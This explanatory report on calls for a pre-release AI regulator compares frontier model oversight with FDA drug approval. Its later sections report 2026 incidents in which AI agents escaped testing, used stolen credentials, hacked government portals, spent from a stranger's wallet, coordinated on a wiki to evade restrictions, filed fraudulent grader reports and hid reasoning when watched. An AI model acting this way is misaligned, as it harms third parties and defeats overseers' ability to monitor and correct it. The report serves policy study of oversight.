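# Independent oversight of AI companies and the missing pre-release safety regulator

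## What are people asking for when they call for an FDA for AI?

In the United States, a company that builds a new AI model decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release, even if it is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A drug company, by contrast, may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has reviewed the evidence and approved it. As of early December 2026, no federal law sets a similar condition for AI, and "an FDA for AI" is the popular name for proposals that would create one.

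People who call for an FDA for AI agree more about the complaint than about the remedy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, makes the typical complaint that companies decide which of their models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and that outsiders usually step in only after something has gone wrong. The proposed remedies range from a published report to a federal veto.

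### From training to release

Suppose a large American developer starts building a new frontier model in December 2026. The first step is training, in which computers adjust a vast set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Lawmakers often define frontier models by the amount of computing used in training. The company needs nobody's permission to start. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is the company's own published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger.

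During and after training, staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, in several ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company spent more than six months testing and improving the model. OpenAI chose to do all of this work, which included a preliminary check by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. In another test, GPT-4 refused more than 99% of the time to produce content that OpenAI's rules disallow.

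The next stage is internal use, when the company uses the model for its own work, including research on the next model. This stage can start well before a release, and some models are never released. The company again needs no one's permission, though it may choose to give outsiders access. Lorica (2026) noted in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. A rule that applied only at the point of sale, as the FDA comparison suggests, would not cover internal use.

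Many developers next give limited access to selected customers or security firms. The federal government first becomes involved at this stage, and only if the company wants it to. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers volunteer a model for federal review for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

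A company can release a model to the public in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let users send requests to it, which allows the company to watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the model as open weights, which anyone can download and the company cannot take back. Neither way requires outside consent. The voluntary federal review leaves out open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

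The government can still intervene, though. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline, the same week it had widely released Fable 5. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported that the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use too. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one, as 高 reported.

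So "the company decides" is the rule, but the government has made exceptions without a set procedure. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the national security concern behind it. The company still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Many people who ask for an FDA for AI want a similar process, with the test and the standard known before the model is finished.

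### Five kinds of oversight

The AI Now Institute, a research organization, has used the FDA comparison to ask which powers an AI regulator would need. That is a better question than whether to support an "FDA for AI", because the phrase covers at least five different things, and a person can consistently want some of them and oppose others.

The mildest proposal is disclosure. The company tells the public or an agency what it knows, as firms listed on American stock exchanges do when they file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Disclosure lets customers, investors and courts react, but it does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model the day after publishing an alarming result about it.

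Testing means running the product and measuring what happens. Underwriters Laboratories does this for electrical goods, and Lorica, who is otherwise wary of new regulation, would like something similar for AI, with independent standards and engineers who specialize in how products fail. Someone still has to interpret the measurements. GPT-4's refusal rate of more than 99%, for example, implies that it complied with a small share of the forbidden requests. Whether that share was small enough depends on how many people would ask and what they could do with the answers, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

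An audit checks a company's conduct. An accountant who audits a furniture maker compares its books with the accounting rules and doesn't assess the furniture. An AI auditor would check whether a developer followed the safety practices it had promised or that a law required, and might also run some evaluations. The weakness is that a company with an undemanding safety framework can pass. Six developers (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

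Under an approval regime, a product stays off the market by default until its maker persuades the regulator, whereas with the other kinds of check an official's hesitation doesn't delay the product. Congress has prohibited all marketing of certain products, including drugs, until the FDA reviews and approves the maker's application. *The Fall of FDA Review* (Aaron, 2023) calls this system the agency's core function.

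A license is granted to the person or company that does the work. A state medical board licenses a doctor, who then treats thousands of patients without asking the board about each one, and the board can revoke the license for misconduct. Similarly, a licensed AI developer might train and release several models without seeking approval for each, as long as it met the license's conditions. In debates about AI, people often say "license" when they mean approval of a single model. If each model needs approval, every new one has to wait for the regulator, whereas a licensed company in good standing may not have to wait at all. But a regulator can require a license before training starts, when there is no model yet to approve.

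American practice in December 2026 falls into the first three of these categories. State laws require some disclosure, the federal government tests models whose makers agree, and auditing rests on the White House pledge. Nobody approves frontier models or licenses their developers, and the June executive order states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

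### Where the idea came from

The phrase goes back at least to *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) by Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department. Tutt was writing about machine-learning systems that drive cars, trade stocks or screen job applicants. He argued that their makers often cannot predict when the systems will fail or explain afterwards why they did, and that buyers are even less able to do so. In this respect the systems resemble drugs, which patients cannot judge by looking at the pill.

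Tutt's proposed agency would have sorted algorithms on a scale from fully predictable programs to software that improves itself, and it would have left the great majority alone. For the rest, Tutt described a range of powers. At the milder end, the agency would set standards and require disclosures like those companies make to the SEC, or certification by outside organizations. The strictest power was approval before sale, which Tutt called one of the most aggressive positions an agency could take. An earlier summary by Tutt (2016) reserved it for especially complex algorithms that could seriously endanger health and safety.

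Tutt also considered leaving regulation to the states, or to the agencies that already oversee cars, aircraft and commerce, but preferred one federal body. The same algorithm might one day both drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could then hold it to different standards.

One of Tutt's sample standards would require the maker of a self-driving system to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that the system would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, a benchmark drawn from 2012 road statistics. The standard can be this precise because a car has one job and crashes are easy to count. The idea of an FDA for AI has since moved from the systems Tutt mostly discussed to frontier models, which are much harder to grade because they do thousands of jobs and have no agreed equivalent of the accident rate.

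Altman presented the best-known version of the proposal to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. His written testimony suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, along with internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. He went further when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, according to the rush record published by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit whether models met the stated thresholds. His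 answer combined licensing, testing and auditing, and it comes close to approval too, since a model that failed the tests could not be deployed.

Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the comparison with the FDA explicitly. He asked for a safety review before any product reached something like a hundred million people, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think a new agency was needed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether such tools should require a license, she answered that some potentially should.

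When Senator Mazie Hirono asked Altman what a licensing scheme would look like, he said he had in mind one for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and not for what models could do at the time. He said getting there might take a long while. He also told the senators that OpenAI had used the months after GPT-4's training partly to decide what standards the model should meet before release, which means the company both set the standards and judged whether GPT-4 met them.

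When Altman appeared before the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his position two years earlier. By the time of the 2025 hearing, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations.

The idea returned unexpectedly in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws in software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting all new models before release, although some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. The June order took this more limited approach. Proposals also multiplied outside government,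 including one for an industry-funded regulator modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggests that industry and the administration might converge on this design.

In 2023 the case for review rested mainly on dangerous skills that future models might have, and the head of a leading developer was asking for licensing that he thought current models did not need. By 2026 models had those skills, and an administration that had taken office promising to remove rules was using directives and requests to hold back particular models. Congress had still not passed a law that says when the government may do so.

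Whether it should pass one depends first on whether outside testing is needed, given that developers already test their models and have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. If it is needed, can it work even though a model may behave differently after release than it did in the test? If it can work, should it be done by a federal agency, private evaluators, or a body that the industry pays for and the government supervises?

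## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold, and how far does the comparison hold?

A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before the FDA will approve it. Selling the drug without approval is illegal and can lead to seizure of the product, fines and criminal charges. Because the company has to supply the proof, the FDA can keep a drug off the market by finding the evidence insufficient, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

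### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Developers begin with laboratory and animal studies, which give a first idea of whether a compound is toxic and at what dose. They then need the FDA's permission to test it on people, so they submit the animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a team that includes a medical officer, a statistician and a chemist has 30 days to respond. The team can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but it rarely does and more often suggests improvements.

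Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, for several months to learn how much the body tolerates. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and involves up to several hundred patients, whom researchers monitor for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 lasts one to four years, involves 300 to 3,000 patients, and is meant to show whether the drug helps a specific group of people. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through the first phase, 33% through the second, and 25–30% through the third. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

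Before a trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success. For a cancer drug, the endpoint might be survival, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as tumor shrinkage. The agreement stops a company from measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that came out well.

The company then files its application, normally with data from two large controlled trials. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review within ten months and a priority review, for serious illnesses without an adequate treatment, within six, according to Psychiatric Times. A drug isn't automatically approved if its review runs late. Reviewers go through the data, sometimes inspect the company's records or consult a committee of outside experts, and approve the drug or ask for more evidence.

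Even a good trial will miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If it affects one in 2,000, it will harm about 2,500 people once five million have taken the drug. So the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It collects reports from doctors, insurers and companies, searches electronic health records, and can require further studies, add warnings or withdraw the drug.

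The FDA is much weaker after it approves a drug, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), because companies have the strongest reason to cooperate while they are waiting for permission to sell. For example, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

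### How the agency won its powers

The first federal drug law, in 1906, dealt mainly with false labels and let companies sell drugs they had never tested. Attempts to strengthen it failed for most of the 1930s. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with an untested, toxic solvent, and more than a hundred people died, including children. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

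The 1938 law was still milder than today's system. According to *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a drug. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

Thalidomide changed this. Doctors in many countries prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), it caused an estimated 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths, and deformities in 20,000 children. The FDA had used the veto it gained in 1938 to keep the drug off the US market, but some American doctors had received it for experiments, which the law barely regulated.

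Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs that did little. The thalidomide scandal gave the reformers the support they had lacked. The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the 180-day limit, so no drug could go on sale without the agency's approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that governments should regulate AI before a comparable disaster. The history also suggests that preparation matters, since reformers had been working on the problem for years before the disasters that led to the 1938 and 1962 laws.

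By the 1980s, the most common complaint about the FDA was that its reviews took too long. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies user fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the fee for an application with clinical data at $4,600,753 for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Application fees supply a fifth of the fee revenue and annual charges supply the rest, according to a Federal Register notice for the previous year. Congress must renew the system every five years, and the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists September 2027 as the end of the current term. The AI Now Institute objects that the companies gain leverage over the FDA because it must regularly submit its budget to them.

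Medical devices face lighter rules than drugs unless they are especially risky. The FDA sorts them into three classes, and the highest, which includes devices that keep patients alive, needs full approval. Many others can take a faster route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device resembles one already on the market. That older device may have been cleared the same way. After several generations, the newest device can have little in common with the one regulators first examined, a problem known as "predicate creep". A similar shortcut for AI would probably have the same problem sooner, since each frontier model resembles the last one and is somewhat more capable.

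### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful product or hold back a good one, and people have long accused the FDA of both. An essay on drug regulation in the Cato Institute's online archive noted that some critics thought the agency approved drugs too readily and others thought it rejected them too readily, with no obvious way to decide who was right. The harm from holding back a good drug is harder to see. The family of someone who dies from a drug can sue the company and testify to Congress, while a patient who dies waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug, even when holding back a good one leads to more deaths.

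More testing lowers the risk of approving a harmful drug but increases the harm from delaying a good one. Suppose a new drug would probably save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of testing would reveal the defect. On average, waiting prevents 500 deaths (5% of 10,000) but leads to 950 others (95% of 1,000), so the regulator should approve the drug now. If the defect would kill 30,000 people, waiting prevents 1,500 deaths and becomes the better choice. The answer depends heavily on the size and likelihood of a rare disaster, and nobody knows the size or likelihood of one from frontier AI.

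Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how much the 1962 amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. He first built an equation that explained how many new drugs companies had introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had stayed the same, close to the earlier average. Companies actually introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

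This fall would have been welcome if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked at demand for new drugs after doctors and patients had tried them. If exaggerated advertising had misled buyers before 1962, demand should have dropped sharply as people learned the truth, but it didn't. Peltzman put the lost benefits at $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. By his estimate, the amendments saved at most $150 million on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. On balance, they were like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

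Economists soon debated the study, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal. The forecast uses only 15 years of data and attributes the whole shortfall to the law, though thalidomide might have made companies more cautious anyway. A comparison with Britain, which also had thalidomide victims, partly answers the second objection. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

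A deeper objection is that demand may not show whether a drug works. Reason, a magazine that admired the study, predicted that defenders of the FDA would raise it, and they have a point. Patients can tell whether a painkiller helps, but they can't tell from personal experience whether a pill has prevented a heart attack, which is why researchers run trials. Peltzman did check the results against evaluations by experts at the American Medical Association, who raised doubts about 16 of 80 new drugs from just before the amendments and 9 of 94 from afterwards. The share of doubtful drugs fell by about half, but Peltzman thought the difference could be due to chance and was in any case too small in dollars to change the conclusion.

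Peltzman also left safety out of the 1973 article and wrote that its method was unsuited to unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He covered these in a companion study and concluded that including them made the amendments look worse. The gap in the 1973 article matters a great deal for AI because the case for reviewing frontier models rests largely on rare, very large harms.

Later research supports the view that the rules were expensive. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that the rules were a major cause of higher costs and risks in drug development, and that large multinational firms had come to dominate innovation. Mulligan (2022) estimated in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Mulligan also argued that a full account must include what people do while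 they wait for approval, since many turn to unproven treatments that the FDA doesn't control. Users waiting for a reviewed AI model could likewise turn to an unreviewed one.

Faster review can make safety problems more likely, however. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later wrote about AI with Ezell, and two colleagues studied drug approvals after Congress set review deadlines in 1992. Approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline, the Harvard Gazette (2008) reported. Of 97 drugs approved in that window, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others, according to the original figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Drugs approved after the deadline did better than those approved just before it, whereas they should have done worse if the late approvals were simply the harder cases. Carpenter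 cautioned that no one could say of any single drug that two more months would have made the difference.

The painkiller Vioxx was one of the drugs approved at the deadline. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as *News Briefs* recounted. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one in a patient on Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the extra cases. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. It counted 21.2 withdrawals or new warnings of the most serious kind per 100 drugs approved before the law, and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. This is weaker evidence than the deadline study because other things also changed over those years, including how well doctors and regulators detected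 problems.

### Is a frontier model enough like a drug?

The two institutes that have examined the comparison most closely disagree about what should need approval before release. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications, such as software that screens job applicants, much better than the general models underneath them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to require approval for the general model, and a separate approval for high-risk applications.

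The disagreement starts with a product's stated use. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition and may advertise only the effects it has demonstrated. Doctors can prescribe the drug for something else, but they are trained and can lose their licenses. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses, so the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could test one for safety and effectiveness in advance. A regulator could insist on a list, as the FDA does for gene editing. That would work for a model sold to read X-rays, but it would do little to stop someone from using a general chatbot to write malicious software, because that person doesn't need an approved application. Ada Lovelace's gate is better suited to that sort of harm, while AI Now's is better suited to mistakes in hiring or medicine, which depend on the setting.

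A drug also stays chemically the same from the trial to the pharmacy, while an AI model changes after release. Developers revise it, customers train it further on their own data, and programmers connect it to tools that let it act. Any of these steps can change the risk. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would struggle to decide what counts as a new product, or whether an accident with one version is evidence about another.

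The FDA already has a partial solution for medical software that changes after approval. The maker of an AI device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new review, though a new use still needs a new approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood, with a target of 98% accuracy. The maker might retrain the software on more pictures of veins and release the new version as long as it still met the target, but it would have to go back to the FDA before the software could be used to inject drugs.

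A frontier developer could similarly get permission in advance to repair safeguards or make a model cheaper to run. It would be hard to decide when an update amounts to a new use, because training that makes a model better at programming can also make it better at breaking into computers. A plan for a frontier model would therefore need to limit what the updated model can do, as well as list the permitted changes.

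Such limits depend on measuring risk, which is much easier for drugs than for AI. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely and how severe it is. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do this for frontier AI, where some of the feared events have never happened. Developers test for dangerous skills, but people disagree about how much a good result proves. AI's benefits are no easier to measure. The FDA approves chemotherapy that makes patients very ill because it can weigh the illness against longer survival. A reviewer who measured only an AI model's dangers would have no principled way to approve one that was both risky and extremely useful.

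The volunteers in a drug trial resemble the patients who will later take the drug, and they consent to the risk and bear most of it. But the people AI puts at risk are often not its users. An employer may buy software that rejects a job applicant, or someone may use a model to launch a cyberattack on a hospital. A trial with consenting users would not show how those people fare, especially when the user is trying to cause harm.

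A model that runs on the developer's own computers is easier to withdraw than a drug. The company can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, while recalled pills may sit in bathroom cabinets for years. Open weights are much harder to recall than pills, because anyone can copy them easily and the copies never run out. Theft raises the same problem before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that an abandoned drug on a company's shelf is little danger to the public, but a thief who copies an unreleased model has a working product. A review at the point of sale would come too late to prevent such a theft.

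The FDA also gets help from doctors, who decide whether to prescribe a drug, and insurers, who decide whether to pay for it. A company would therefore find it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely in secret. AI has few equivalent checks, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centers could notice it. In one respect, approval may work better for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies behave well with the FDA because their future profits depend on its next decisions. Frontier developers replace their best models far more often than drug companies replace their best drugs, so they would need the regulator's goodwill even more.

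The lack of good measurements need not rule out an approval process for AI models. The AI Now Institute, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell give a more mixed history, in which the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and cancer research that the agency influenced but didn't control. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, before the modern randomized drug trial existed, and gave officials only 180 days to object. An AI regulator could begin with similarly modest powers and gain stronger ones as the tests improved.

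## Why should companies not be the only judges of their own models?

A developer that judges its own model has a financial interest in finding it safe enough, because otherwise it can't sell the model. Many other businesses are in the same position, though. A furniture maker decides whether its chairs are sturdy, and few people want a federal agency to approve each new chair. Supporters of outside review therefore have to explain how an AI company differs from a furniture maker.

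### The argument and its opponents

The argument for independent oversight has four premises. Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who neither built the model nor paid for it. Competition discourages delay, because a company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. The company knows more about its model than anyone else, so outsiders can't correct a bad decision before the release. And some releases can't be undone, most obviously when the company publishes the model's weights.

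If all four are true, even a company with careful, decent managers will release some models it should have held back, and nobody outside will find out in time.

Opponents reject different premises. People who would rely on the courts deny that outsiders must bear the harm, since victims who can sue will make the company pay. People who trust the market doubt that a company that delays will lose business to rivals, because a bank or hospital may prefer a reliable model that took longer. Supporters of gradual release point out that a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and they expect to learn more from real use than from laboratory tests.

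Hardly anyone denies that the company knows the most about its model, but opponents of independent oversight conclude from this that an official who knows less will make worse decisions. This is a serious objection. The four premises show at most that a company's judgment is biased toward release. Regulators are biased too, usually toward refusing approval, as the history of the FDA suggests, so the company's greater knowledge may still lead it to better decisions.

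### An illustration

In an invented example, releasing a model would earn the company $2 billion and be worth $3 billion to society as a whole, including the company, but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The company can lose at most $100 billion, because that is all it is worth. Its expected loss is 1% of that, or $1 billion, so it comes out $1 billion ahead on average and releases the model. Society's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so society comes out $2 billion behind on average.

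The company hasn't lied or made a mistake here. It would release the model at any risk below 2%, where its expected loss equals its $2 billion gain. Society should accept a risk of only up to 0.6%, since 0.6% of $500 billion is $3 billion. An outside judge is useful when the risk is between 0.6% and 2%. Below that range a review only causes delay, and above it the company would hold the model back anyway.

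The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the worst case were $100 billion and the courts made the company pay for all of it, the company would still refuse any risk above 2%. Society would accept up to 3%, because it gains more from the release than the company does, so the company would be too cautious. With these numbers, the company becomes too bold only when the possible harm exceeds $150 billion. The argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, which the courts can handle.

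Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose three more months of safety work would halve the risk to 0.5%, but would cost the company $600 million in sales to a rival. The work would reduce the company's expected loss by only $500 million, so the company skips it. Yet the work would have reduced society's expected loss by $2.5 billion, and the delay would have cost society less than $600 million, because many customers would have bought the rival's model instead.

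No one knows the real figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of harm before it deploys a model, for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. Those two numbers matter most in the illustration, and the company that estimates them also earns the $2 billion.

### What went wrong in 2026

Most public evidence about how developers respond when their models misbehave comes from one company, OpenAI. In July 2026, it revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI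 called the incident a "warning shot". In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress complained that the company had failed to notice the break-in for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its agents had done things nobody authorized. The page listed 19 cases by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent's written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. In another case, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 family found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made a payment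 from it. OpenAI found out in September.

A test just before release would have come too late to protect the owner of the wallet or Hugging Face, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, treats the break-in as strong evidence of failures in containment and monitoring. It considers the break-in weaker evidence about how well OpenAI trains its models to behave, since the company hasn't disclosed what training these models had received.

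The incidents could still have helped an outside examiner decide whether a model was ready for release. The wallet payment took place in the same month that OpenAI gave the first partners access to GPT-5.6, and the company's files contained a record of it. But OpenAI had full access to those files and missed the payment for more than two months, so an examiner with a few weeks and less access would probably have missed it too. Automated graders, the AI models that score other models' work, did not help much either. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct. On October 6, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

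Outside testing can also cause incidents of this kind. OpenAI has described cases in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations by third parties, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers used versions with reduced safeguards. A law requiring more testing would need rules for containing the models during the tests.

The 19 cases don't show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company that searches its logs and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which the evaluator began for a report on early 2026, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. Such a catalogue can include only cases that somebody has noticed and reported.

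### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

The best-documented delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

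OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tips from the public. The first 54 or so days of that delay may reflect how hard it is to find one break-in among billions of runs. The last 29 are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. The government was slow as well. Its staff took about a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

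Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that Australia planned a new regulator in response. A pre-release test would not have prevented the breach. The agent was for internal use and lacked the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on public models, so even a perfect test of the public version would have revealed little about the agent. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened the delay by weeks.

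A second case is worse for the company because outsiders discovered the problem before it disclosed anything. In May, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board to discuss ways around their restrictions. OpenAI knew about this, but *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company kept quiet for weeks. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* credits the discovery to two outside researchers, who came across about 15,000 edits by searching the internet.

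OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki similar to problems it had already disclosed. It also said the AI field had no clear standard for reporting such misbehavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is partly true. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki didn't fit either category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out. Still, without a standard, the company decides what the public learns. The wiki is the clearest evidence in the 2026 record that developers know more than anyone else.

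An approval regime could have made the most difference in the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI disclosed at launch that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, meaning that overseers could learn less about its behavior from its written reasoning. It also disclosed signs that the model concealed its thinking when it was aware of being watched, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). OpenAI's testing worked, and the company was open about the results. It then released the model, and no outsider had the authority to decide whether the benefits justified the risk. A regulator might well have approved Astra too, but it would have had to give reasons and would not have profited from the sales.

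### What employees fear

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

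Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are at companies of this size, and people who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter. But some of the worry is on the record. Anthropic's head of alignment research quoted the chief executive's statement in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

In reply to Axios, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some insiders nevertheless want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, where a pre-release test would not cover them. A test that covered internal use would help more, partly because it would give a worried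 employee someone to talk to besides the executives.

### Three dismissals

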